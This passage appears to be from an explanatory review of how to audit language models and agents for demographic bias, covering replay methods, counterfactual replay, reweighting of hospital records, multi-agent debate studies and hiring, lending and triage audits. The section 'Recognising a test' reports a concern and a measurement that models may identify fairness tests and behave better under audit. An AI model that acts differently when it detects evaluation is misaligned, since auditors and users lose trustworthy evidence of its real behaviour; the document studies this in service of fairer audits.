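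$$\text{excess}=\bar d_{\text{Emily–Latoya}}-\tfrac12\left(\bar d_{\text{Emily–Emily}}+\bar d_{\text{Latoya–Latoya}}\right)$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of runs, and *d* can be either distance. If the name has no effect, the expected excess is zero. With five runs per name, there are 25 pairs between the names and 10 within each name.

Suppose the agent requests payslips in 20% of Emily's runs and 50% of Latoya's, and the paths are otherwise identical. Two paths that differ in this step are 0.25 apart in order, as in the table above. Two of Emily's runs differ 32% of the time, so their average distance is 0.08. Two of Latoya's runs differ 50% of the time, as does a pair with one run from each name, so the average distance is 0.125 in both cases. The average of the two within-name distances is 0.1025, so the excess is 0.125 − 0.1025 = 0.0225.

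A gap of 30 percentage points in payslip requests produces an excess of about 0.02 because the distance, like the flip rate, depends on the square of the gap. A tester who compared the names only with Latoya's own reruns would find no excess. To judge whether an excess is more than chance, the tester can use the randomization test described earlier, shuffling the names among the ten runs of each application.

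Counting payslip requests would be far more sensitive in this example and would show which woman faces the extra demand, but the tester has to think of counting them. Path distances can detect a difference that nobody anticipated, such as more frequent referrals to a fraud team. A sensible procedure is to use the distances on one set of applications to find steps that seem to differ, then count those steps on new applications with a signed test.

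### Hold the later steps fixed, or let them follow?

Once the agent has asked Latoya for payslips, it bases its next decision on information it doesn't have about Emily. If the payslips show that much of Latoya's income is overtime, the agent may offer her a smaller loan. An applicant's name may therefore change the last decision even if it directly influenced only the first.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when a tester rewords an agent's instructions. τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading. On GAIA, a misreading may lead the agent to start a quite different web search, and later steps build on the misunderstanding.

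In *fixed replay*, the agent receives the same record of earlier steps under both names, and the tester compares only its next action. This prevents a difference at one step from affecting later ones. In *free replay*, each run continues from its own earlier steps to the end. The table shows a hypothetical agent's behaviour under each name.

| | Emily | Latoya |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests payslips | 20% | 50% |
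| Approved without a request | 90% | 90% |
| Approved after a request | 70% | 70% |
| Approved overall | 86% | 80% |

Free replay measures the total effect of the name, which here is a six-point gap in approvals that applicants would experience. Fixed replay measures the name's direct effect on one step. It shows no gap at the final step, whichever record the tester uses, because the agent treats the two names alike there, but it shows the 30-point gap in requests at the earlier step. An auditor who replayed only the final decision would therefore clear this agent, while free replay alone would not show which step to repair.

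The result of a fixed replay can depend on the record. Suppose the agent is suspicious of overtime only when the applicant is called Latoya. A record without payslips would never trigger that suspicion, so the tester should replay the final step both with and without payslips. Some records may be unrealistic. If the agent almost never asks Emily for payslips, the tester learns little about how it treats her in practice by replaying a record in which it did. The record must also exclude any remarks the agent wrote about the other applicant.

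Free replay needs a test environment that responds to the agent's actions. The environment must hold identical payslips for both women and show them only when the agent requests them. Free replay also lets random differences accumulate. If pairs of identical runs have a 10% chance of diverging at each step, 34% of pairs will have diverged after four steps and 65% after ten. The six-stage clinical agent described earlier carried its own actions forward in this way, so some of the noise in its later stages came from earlier ones.

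### Would this particular run have gone differently?

Both kinds of replay produce averages over many runs, but an applicant with a complaint may want to know about a single run. For example, if the agent asked Latoya for payslips, she may want to know what it would have done in that same run if her name had been Emily.

Researchers have tried to answer such questions by reusing the model's randomness in the altered situation. They treat a language model as adding a random number to each possible token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. The model's original choice gives information about the random numbers, since they must have given that token the highest total. The researchers then add random numbers consistent with that choice to the scores in the altered situation, which always makes the original token more likely to be chosen than it would otherwise be.

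Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* why this can mislead. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The tester asks what the agent would have done if it had met a lion instead, when option 2 would be to face it. Replaying the agent word by word makes "2" more likely, so a cautious agent appears bold. The same could happen to a loan agent if an early difference led to a menu on which "2" meant "refuse" instead of "request payslips". If the new menu is longer, the extra options have no random numbers from the original run to replay.

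The remedy that Pona and colleagues propose is to replay the meaning of the action. In the bear example, the method has three steps.

1. Describe the original action by a feature that matters, here caution, and infer what the choice to hide suggests about the agent's luck on that feature.
2. Use that to estimate how likely a cautious action is in the new situation.
3. Divide that probability among the cautious options in proportion to how likely the agent was to choose each one anyway.

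Suppose the agent in the jungle would normally choose option 1 (cautious) 20% of the time, option 2 (bold) 50% and option 3 (cautious) 30%. If its behaviour with the bear raises the estimated chance of caution from 50% to 80%, the method raises the probability of option 1 to 32% and option 3 to 48%, and lowers option 2 to 20%. The method needs only samples of the model's output, so it works on a black box, whereas word-by-word replay requires access to the model's internal scores.

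To test what GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, would have written about the same person in a different style, the researchers altered its internal workings so that male-style biographies became female in style. Word-by-word replay changed the person's most likely profession in 40% of 250 biographies, and the new method did so in 4%. Part of this advantage is built in, because the profession is both the feature the method carries over and the one the test checks. When another language model chose the features instead, they changed at a rate of 38% with word-by-word replay and 12% with the new method.

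The answer depends on which feature the tester chooses. A payslip request could count as "asks for evidence" or as "delays the decision", and each might give a different account of what would have happened to Emily. No observation can settle which account is right, because nobody can rerun Tuesday's case with the same luck and a different name. Pona and colleagues also prove that, averaged over all the luck the agent might have had, their method gives the same probabilities as running the agent in the new situation. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent asks Latoya for payslips more often therefore needs only free replay.

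### When nobody can run the alternative

Free replay isn't possible when the decisions affect real patients. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, must decide repeatedly how much fluid to give and whether to add a drug that raises blood pressure. Researchers can use hospital records to train a policy, a rule that recommends a treatment for each state a patient may be in. They can then run a fixed replay, giving the policy the same recorded states with the patient's sex changed. This shows whether the policy's recommendations depend on sex, but not whether women would survive less often if doctors followed those recommendations.

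To estimate that, researchers reweight past patients, a method called importance sampling. Patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends count for more, and the others count for less or not at all. If *π* is the policy's probability of choosing the treatment *a* that the patient received in state *s*, and *b* is the doctors' probability of choosing it, patient *i* gets the weight

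$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{b(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}$$

where the product runs over all of the patient's treatment decisions *t*. Suppose the policy always recommends the drug in a certain state and doctors gave it to 20% of patients in that state. Those who received it have their weight multiplied by 1/0.2 = 5, because they stand in for the four in five who did not. The weight of the others becomes zero. The estimated survival rate under the policy is the total weight of the survivors divided by the total weight of all patients.

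The weights multiply over a sequence, so a few patients can end up dominating the estimate. The usual warning sign is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If everyone has the same weight, it equals the number of patients. If one person has all the weight, it equals 1.

A hypothetical hospital has records of 2,000 patients, 40 of them in a small subgroup. Each patient had five treatment decisions, and the policy recommends exactly one option for each decision. For 37 of the 40, the doctors departed from the policy at least once, so those patients have weights of zero. The other three have weights of 40, 4 and 4. The subgroup's effective sample size is 48² / (1,600 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 / 1,632, or about 1.4.

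If the patient with a weight of 40 survived and the other two died, the estimated survival rate for the subgroup is 40/48, or 83%. If she died and the others survived, it is 17%. The records contain 40 people from the subgroup, but the estimate depends almost entirely on one of them. If the hospital's other patients have weights in the same proportions, the effective sample size for the whole hospital is about 71. A reader might accept that small number without realising that the subgroup contributes almost nothing to it.

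Researchers often cap large weights to steady such estimates. With a cap of 10, the three weights become 10, 4 and 4, and the effective sample size rises to about 2.5. But if the first patient is the only survivor, the cap alone lowers the estimate from 83% to 56%. Capping reduces the influence of patients whose treatment was unusual, so it pulls the estimate towards the results of what doctors already do. Researchers can also predict the missing outcomes with a statistical model. For a subgroup of 40, the model would have to rely mostly on how everyone else responded to treatment, and the subgroup may respond differently.

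The weights can also be wrong. Suppose doctors gave the drug to 40% of all patients in a given state but to only 20% of the subgroup. An analyst who used the overall rate would multiply a subgroup patient's weight by 2.5 instead of 5. After three such decisions, the weight would be about 16 instead of 125. Estimating the rate separately for the subgroup would avoid this error, but 40 patients are too few for a good estimate. If doctors withheld the drug from patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, neither approach would give the right weights.

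A large effective sample size therefore does not guarantee a sound estimate or indicate fairness. If the policy matched the doctors' probabilities at every step, each of the 40 patients would have a weight of 1 and the effective sample size would be 40, however badly those doctors had treated the subgroup.

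## Can a group difference appear or vanish before the final decision?

A hospital could have several copies of a language model discuss a patient before choosing an urgency level, so that they might correct one another's mistakes. But the copies may not correct a bias they all share. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tracked a racial difference through such discussions, from the copies' first answers to their final decision as a team.

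They used 120 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. In each description, a phrase such as "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male", and every other word stayed the same. Each team had five agents running the same model. Each agent rated the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and decided on lab tests, imaging, admission, pain relief and mental-health referral. The agents answered alone at first, then revised their answers in two rounds of debate. In a separate final call, the model acted as the senior doctor and made the team's decision based on the five answers.

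The researchers compared four arrangements, which differ only in whose answers an agent reads during the debate.

| Arrangement | What each agent reads |
|---|---|
| Shared pool | The answers of all four others |
| Ring | The answers of its two neighbours |
| Chain | The answer of the agent before it |
| Hub | One central agent reads the other four, and they read only the central agent |

Five open-weight models in four arrangements make 20 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times.

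### The gap was there before the debate

In all 20 combinations, the teams rated the Black version of the patients as more urgent on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 levels. The averages are small because only a few ratings changed, each by a whole level. For example, Qwen3's shared-pool team rated the Black version more urgent in 23 of 360 pairs of runs and the White version more urgent in 6, an average difference of 17/360, or 0.047 levels.

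Wang and colleagues conclude that debate can amplify the gap, because every model had at least one arrangement in which the final gap matched or exceeded the initial one. Their own results give reason to doubt this. The agents first answer before reading anything from one another, so any difference between arrangements at that stage is random. The table shows the size of those random differences and each model's average gap before and after the debate.

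| Model | First-answer gap in the four arrangements | Average gap, first answers | Average gap, final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.033 to 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| Mistral | 0.022 to 0.086 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| MedGemma | 0.033 to 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Phi-4 | 0.014 to 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Llama | 0.047 to 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.049 |

The gap in Mistral's first answers alone varied more between arrangements than the final gap did across all 20 combinations. The average gap over the 20 combinations was 0.044 both before and after the debate. It grew in 12 combinations, shrank in 7 and stayed the same in 1. If each change were a coin toss, there would be a 72% chance that every model had at least one arrangement in which the gap grew. The study shows that debate did not remove the gap, but it gives little reason to think that any arrangement made it larger.

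### How much of this is race?

In the first answers, changing the stated race changed the urgency rating in 6.2% to 10.6% of pairs, depending on the model. Those rates alone are weak evidence of an effect of race, because answers can also change when the same input is rerun. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that identical reruns changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their agents' actions, while Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, measured a rate of only 0.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. Wang and colleagues don't report a rerun rate for their models, so their argument depends on the direction of the changes.

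| Model | Black version rated more urgent | White version rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 80 | 25 |
| Mistral | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 93 | 24 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 |
| Llama | 99 | 11 |

If these changes were independent, even a split of 80 to 25 would have a p-value below one in a million. But each model's 1,440 pairs come from the same 120 cases, each used 12 times. The 80 changes could come from as few as seven cases and the 25 from as few as three, and a split of seven to three could easily arise by chance. This is the most pessimistic reading, and the changes are probably spread over many more cases. Wang and colleagues count runs instead of cases and present all their figures as descriptive estimates. A randomization test that swapped the labels for all 12 uses of a case together would show how strong the evidence is.

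The consistency is still hard to dismiss. The difference runs in the same direction in all five models, and in 22 of 25 comparisons on the other five decisions, the Black version also received more care than the White version. The Hispanic version came out as more urgent than the White version in 19 of the 20 combinations, and the Asian version did in 18. Every comparison uses the same White version, so the word "White" may be lowering a patient's urgency rather than the other labels raising it.

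An audit of accuracy would not have detected this. On the 60 cases with a reference rating from the hospital records, the average error for the Black and White versions differed by at most 0.044 levels in any combination. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so a shift towards greater urgency often made a rating more accurate. Wang and colleagues still object to the shift, because emergency departments have limited capacity and care should not depend on a label.

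### Why the last step is too late

One of the 120 patients had a history of cardiac arrest and a fever two days after a medical procedure. When he was described as White, all five Qwen3 agents rated him 3, both at first and at the end of the debate. When he was described as Black, three agents first rated him 2 and two rated him 3, but those two switched in the first round of debate, and the final rating was a unanimous 2.

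Changing only the final call had little effect on the gap. In one test, Wang and colleagues instructed it to ignore demographics, and in another they removed every mention of race from its input. Each change moved the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, in no consistent direction. The final call still had access to five ratings that race had already influenced.

Wang and colleagues also told every agent to recognise and set aside stereotypes before answering. This widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations and raised the average from 0.044 to 0.071, a much clearer change than debate produced. The instruction mentions race, so it may have drawn the agents' attention to race, although the study doesn't test this. Wang and colleagues suggest that the instruction failed because the disparity lies in how the team combines its answers. That seems wrong, since the agents' separate first answers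 already had the full gap.

Removing race before the first answer prevents the group difference, because the two versions then become the same text. With race removed, the average error in a shared pool stayed within 0.04 levels of the ordinary team's. Young and Matthews removed name, age and gender from their cases, and Gemini-3-Flash's agreement with human triage ratings fell by only 2.3%. Removing the label still leaves any clues in the rest of the record, such as a neighbourhood.

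### A difference that was gone by the end

Wang and colleagues also looked for differences between men and women, using one model, Qwen3, and 118 cases. In the hub arrangement, the first answers showed no gap in imaging. Between the first answers and the first round of debate, the gap changed in ten cases, always towards more imaging for men. The gap had disappeared by the final decision.

A split of ten to nothing would happen by chance about once in 500 attempts. But with six decisions and three transitions between stages, a pattern could have turned up in at least 18 places, and the researchers call the finding exploratory. They also report no sex disparity in the final decisions, yet their combined measure of care across all six decisions rose from 0.042 in the first answers to 0.110 at the end. That is small on a scale from −6 to 6, but it does not fit well with the difference having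 vanished.

A temporary difference would not affect any patient if the hospital waited for the final decision. The difference would matter if an agent ordered scans before deciding, like the loan agent that requests payslips.

### Nearly two thousand reasons, none about race

The researchers reran the shared-pool teams for Qwen3 and Mistral and had every agent explain each answer. The final ratings of the Black and White versions differed in 62 of 720 pairs of runs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those pairs mentioned race, so an auditor reading them would have seen no explicit sign of its influence.

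If each of the 62 differences was one level, the reported gaps imply that the Black version of the patient was rated more urgent in about 52 of them and the White version in about 10. Race therefore accounts for the surplus of about 42, or two-thirds of the differences, but the stated reasons never mentioned race. Each agent was given only one version of the patient, so it could not have compared the two.

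Only 12 of all 23,021 explanations mentioned a demographic trait, so one would expect about one mention among the 1,983. Finding none therefore doesn't support Wang and colleagues' further claim that the reasoning is "cleanest exactly where the committed decisions come apart".

### Comparing versions from outside, or inside

Wang and colleagues call it "disparity laundering" when a system reaches different final decisions for different versions of a patient, each version's record looks reasonable on its own, and no part of the system compares the versions. To detect it, they propose a cross-version audit, which runs the whole system once for each version and compares the final decisions. This applies the matched-pair test to a team instead of a single model.

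One run per version is not enough to judge a single case. For one patient, Qwen3's shared-pool team rated the White version 4, 3 and 4 in three runs and the Black version 3 every time. The case would count as laundering if judged by the first run but not by the second.

The researchers also tried a "diverse-perspective ensemble", in which each of the five agents reads a different version of the same case, with the patient described as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or with no race given. The agents then debate as before, and the final decision step uses the version with no race. Since the team always uses the same five versions, its decision cannot depend on which race the original record stated.

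After the last round of debate, the researchers compared the agent that had read the Black version with the one that had read the White version. In the shared pool, the gap between these two agents was 67% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's final gap. In the chain, where an agent reads just one other answer, the gap stayed about as large or grew, reaching 0.138 levels for Mistral. When the two agents disagreed at first, they ended up agreeing 88% to 98% of the time in the shared pool but 48% to 65% in the chain.

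These percentages measure different gaps. The ordinary team's gap is between decisions about two versions of a patient, while the ensemble's is between two agents that may have read each other's answers. Agents that share answers tend to agree, whether or not the level they agree on is right, so the reduction shows only that they converged. The equal treatment comes from the design, which is also why the chain's "failure" would not make its final decision depend on the stated race.

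Leaving race out from the start gives the same guarantee with less computation. Wang and colleagues suggest that their ensemble could help when a record contains indirect clues to race, but they did not test this. All five versions would contain the same clues, so it is unclear how the debate would cancel their effect.

### Do more steps make a difference larger?

Pooling several opinions can enlarge a difference even if nobody argues. Suppose five agents each call a patient urgent with probability *p*, independently, and the majority decides. The team then calls the patient urgent with probability

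$$V(p)=10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

| One agent, White version | One agent, Black version | Team, White version | Team, Black version | Team gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 41% | 59% | 19 points |
| 5% | 15% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.5 points |

A ten-point gap nearly doubles when the decision is close and shrinks to a quarter of its size when urgency is rare. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out the same property of majority voting. A debate may behave like a majority vote where agents give way to the majority, as in the fever case. The effect of adding agents would then depend on how many cases are close.

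Morla and colleagues tested whether group differences grow as a model takes on more of an agent's work. They used AgentFairBench, their name-based benchmark for hiring, lending and triage. In the simplest condition, the model decides directly. In the others, it first reasons step by step, simulates an advocate and a sceptic reaching a consensus, or states whether it would request one more piece of information. They collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B.

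Of 34 combinations of model, task and condition, 30 showed no significant difference between groups. The other four were all in hiring, and in each, candidates with White men's names had the lowest average score. The highest and lowest groups were only 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. Two of the four results came from direct decisions and two from the imagined panel, so the difference did not grow with the added deliberation.

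White men's names also came last in both halves of the hiring profiles, the original twelve and the twelve added later. The researchers give this a p-value of 0.028, which is one-sixth times one-sixth. That calculation is right only if they had predicted beforehand which group would come last. Otherwise, the p-value should be the chance that both halves put the same group last, whichever group it is. That chance is one in six, so the result is much weaker evidence.

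The information requests resemble the payslip example. In hiring, Haiku asked for more information in 10 of 60 calls about Black women and 5 of 60 about White women. The test across all six groups showed no significant difference (p = 0.78), but with so few requests it was unlikely to detect a difference unless it was large.

Each condition in AgentFairBench is a single call to the model, so the model only imagines the panel's members and gets no reply if it requests information. The benchmark can therefore show whether asking for deliberation changes a decision, but not whether a group difference accumulates when the output of one step feeds into the next. Morla and colleagues say that the prediction of amplification is "not refuted", because their test lacked the power to refute it. Wang and colleagues had agents read one another's answers, but the group gaps they measured were too noisy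 to show moderate growth.

Studies that report amplification often don't measure whether a group difference grows. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026), agents divided 100% of their preference among three people of different ages, sexes and races, then passed their reasoning along a chain. The preferences became more lopsided at each step. But if one scenario drifts towards a woman and the next towards a man, both become more lopsided without either sex gaining overall. The final choices of one four-agent chain did favour younger people, women and Black people. However, the sample instructions in the paper tell the first agent to consider age, race and gender, which makes this a poor test of unprompted bias.

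In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly told agents to favour one sex when predicting which students would pass a maths course. With Gemini-3, biasing each of three agents separately in favour of women shifted the predictions by 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, a total of 0.188, while biasing all three together shifted them by 0.366. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only two of the five models, although the paper presents this as a general pattern. Adding a conventional statistical predictor and an agent to settle disagreements cut the average effect of biasing the predicting agent alone by 74%.

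In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) ran real debates between three different models. The accuracy gap between men and women typically shrank slightly, by a median of 3% on income data and 8% on credit data, relative to a single member's gap. A few teams had far larger gaps than their members. These increases look especially large because the researchers divide by the member's own gap, which may be close to zero. In one team, members with gaps of about 11 percentage points produced a joint gap of 13. The income test used 488 people, so different answers for fewer than ten of them could cause that change.

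Two smaller results also suggest that group differences can shrink. In Wang and colleagues' test of a shared pool with one agent from each of their five models, the gap fell from 0.044 to 0.017 over three runs. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, tested a diagnostic system on ten cases and found smaller racial differences on most measures when it searched for information before answering. But that system took most of its answer from a library of cases with expert diagnoses, so the library may have reduced the differences more than the extra steps did.

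The way agents interact can reverse the result. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports that competition between agents limited the spread of stereotypes with GPT-4o-mini but amplified them most with a Qwen model. Longer reasoning by a single model can also change more decisions. When Young and Matthews asked for step-by-step reasoning in triage, changing the patient's gender altered more ratings in four of five models. Some of that increase could be extra randomness, since longer answers give a model more chances to diverge.

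Settling the question would require testing the same cases at one, two, four and eight real steps, with many more patients. If 8% of ratings change by one level, estimating a single gap to within 0.02 levels takes about 750 separate cases, six times as many as Wang and colleagues used.

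## Would another test, or the same test a year later, give the same result?

Audits of similar decisions have reached opposite conclusions about language models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits, most of them about hiring. Two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found that models penalised them, and two had mixed results. One of the two with mixed results, by Nghiem and colleagues, tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. Both models favoured candidates with women's names when choosing from a group, but suggested lower salaries for women when judging one candidate at a time.

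### Rating requests or ranking them

Lukk suspected that the form of the question caused much of the disagreement. To test this, Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for charitable help with medical bills, rent or education, and added names that signalled one of four races and one of two genders. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

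| Compared with White claimants | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 (not significant) |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

Only Asian claimants had a significant advantage in one task and a significant disadvantage in the other. The effects are also tiny. A gap of 0.067 positions amounts to Asian claimants dropping one place in one of every fifteen rankings. The reason for needing help mattered far more than the name. When dividing the money, the models gave claimants whose problem had an outside cause, such as a layoff, $469 more on average than claimants whose own choice had caused it.

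When the appeals were identical except for the names, most models divided the money equally almost every time. Lukk also disguised the test by giving each name a different appeal. The typical model then divided the money equally in only 2% of the race comparisons, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. But Lukk averaged the absolute values of the models' gaps, as Veldanda did when comparing explanations, so random variation from the different appeals would have raised the average even if the names had no effect. Lukk had no disguised control set in which all the names came from the same group, which would have measured that variation.

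### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* included that control. It tested whether Lukk's reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five recent models. For each field, the researchers took twelve invented profiles from the benchmark by Morla and colleagues and varied the names. The models rated a single profile, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four profiles with ties allowed.

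The researchers planned 36 comparisons across the three fields, the three forms of question and four group differences (Black, Hispanic and Asian against White, and women against men). None was significant after correction for multiple tests. Before correction, Black applicants had slightly higher ratings than White applicants in hiring (by 0.047 points, interval 0.002 to 0.092) and in lending (by 0.045, interval 0.016 to 0.074). These differences are in the same direction as Lukk's and about half the size.

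In hiring, lending and triage, the data rule out a rating advantage as large as Lukk's 0.09 points. For rankings, the researchers added 600 sets of four candidates in hiring and could then rule out a gap of more than 0.052 positions between Black and White candidates. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they would probably have missed a penalty as small as Lukk's. Tests with planted gaps confirmed this limit. In the triage rankings, the analysis clearly detected gaps of 0.25 or more but could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

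A more serious weakness is that the main test and the extra hiring rankings both concerned Black candidates, for whom Lukk had found no ranking penalty. Lukk's clearest reversal was for Asian claimants. For Asian candidates in hiring, the study found a difference between rating and ranking of −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24. A large reversal is therefore unlikely, but one as small as Lukk's remains possible.

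The researchers also reran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Black claimants again had higher ratings and Asian claimants lower rankings, but neither difference was significant. The researchers' suggestion that something about the aid appeals produces the effect remains a guess.

### Being listed first, and a false alarm about wording

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest group difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the study could not establish that the effect of being listed first is really larger. The listing order did not distort the group comparisons, because each race appeared equally often in each position.

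The researchers also reworded the instructions, and one new version seemed to lower the ratings of Black candidates by 0.32 points relative to White ones. This came from a flaw in their schedule, which had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications received an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared both groups on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to −0.01. A new run with a balanced schedule produced an effect of +0.01.

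### Recognising a test

A model that identifies a request as a fairness test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. To check whether the models recognized the test, the researchers opened a new session, showed each model one of the requests it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. The question was either multiple-choice, with a fairness test among the options, or open-ended.

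| Content of the request | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, open question |
|---|---|---|
| Same application under names of four races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of four races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names of one group (placebo) | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 50% | 0% |

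The models nearly always identified the transparent audits as tests. For the disguised audits, the estimated rate was 70% with a multiple-choice question and 2% with an open question. The 70% is clearly too high, since the models gave the same answer for 74% of the placebo sets, which contained no group difference to test. The 2% may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Neither question shows what the model inferred while making the original decision.

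Recognition also makes ties hard to interpret. The models ranked all four candidates equally whenever the applications differed only in race, and they also did so when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. The ties in the race test could mean that the models were hiding a preference, but a tie is also the right answer for equally qualified candidates. Lukk had argued that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when the reason for needing help differed. The hobby control is a better comparison, because a hobby is irrelevant to the decision, unlike the reason for needing help.

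### Naming the employer

The hiring requests in that study did not describe an employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding details about the employer can create a gap. They had models decide which candidates to interview, using about 110 real information technology CVs with names that signalled race and gender. Each prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

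With a simple prompt, the gaps in recommendation rates between groups of candidates were close to zero. When the researchers added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. For the open model Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Across the study, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

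The form of the answer mattered too. When the three commercial models had to reason before deciding, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that test, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version, because the newer one rejected nearly everyone.)

A model that rejects or accepts nearly everyone can't show a large gap in interview rates, however much names affect its scores. If the scores follow a bell curve and a name adds a tenth of a standard deviation, the name raises the interview rate by about 4 points when half of the candidates pass, but by only 0.3 points when 99% do. The gap depends on how many candidates score close to the cut-off. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found a gap of only 0.2 points in yes-or-no hiring decisions, perhaps partly because few of its twelve hiring profiles were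 close calls.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The researchers had derived an internal signal for race from other texts, and neutralising it in the open models greatly reduced this preference. That suggests the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' reputations.

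### Women favoured for interviews, men for pay

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries from 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model acted once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

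The male and female versions of these CVs had different titles, pronouns and descriptions as well as different names. In one example, the woman was "understanding" and a "people manager", while the man was "technical" and a "technical lead". An employer might pay a technical lead more regardless of sex. To separate the effect of identity from the effect of the descriptions, Keita and colleagues took 300 CVs and combined each identity with each set of descriptions. The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter.

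| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded descriptions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The first column is the proper matched-pair result. When the models acted as the senior expert, only Llama showed a significant effect of identity alone, while the descriptions still mattered for all four models. The racial differences varied by model. For the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. These differences are also hard to interpret because models asked to identify the candidate's group recognised the White versions as White only 8% of the time. In most of the other cases, they answered that they could not tell.

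The male salary advantage and the preference for women that Karvonen and Marks found can both hold, because one study was about pay and the other about interviews. Nghiem and colleagues had found both patterns in a single audit. One possible reason is that a model asked for a salary predicts what the labour market would pay, including the existing pay gap, while a model asked whom to interview applies a rule about fair treatment. Neither study tested this explanation.

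### Can a short audit predict a long one?

If results depend on the model, task and setting, auditing every combination is expensive. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested whether a short audit could predict the result of a long one. The study varied the evidence that agents read, not a person's identity. The agents read synthetic posts about remote work, then made six workplace decisions, each on a scale from 0 (office-based) to 2 (remote).

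The short audit compared an agent's decisions after five posts in favour of offices with its decisions after five in favour of remote work. The full test did the same with 45 different posts, most of them on one side. Three models that Usman had not used to develop the method each made the six decisions, which gives 18 cells.

The short and full results had a rank correlation of 0.855. Predicting that the full result would equal the short one gave an average error of 0.167 scale steps, compared with 0.436 for predicting no effect. Usman flagged a cell as susceptible if the short audit showed an effect of at least 0.20. All nine flagged cells had a full effect at least that large, although in one the effect went in the opposite direction. The rule missed four of the 13 cells with a large full effect, three of them from the same model. Passing the short audit was therefore weak evidence that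 an agent was safe.

Prediction also became less reliable when the setting changed. Across seven models, the short audit did not significantly predict decisions when the agents received the 45 posts as a single dossier instead of a feed (p = 0.071). In a separate test of three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, the audit ranked the cells well, but none of the full effects was significant.

The method may not work for demographic audits. One-sided evidence often moved decisions by half a step or more on a three-point scale, but names mostly had much smaller effects in the audits above, so an audit of a few cases would measure mostly noise.

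### The same name a year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The founder's name and university varied while the pitch stayed the same. The main bias was a preference for graduates of elite universities such as Harvard. This preference was large enough to track over time, though an investor might defend it.

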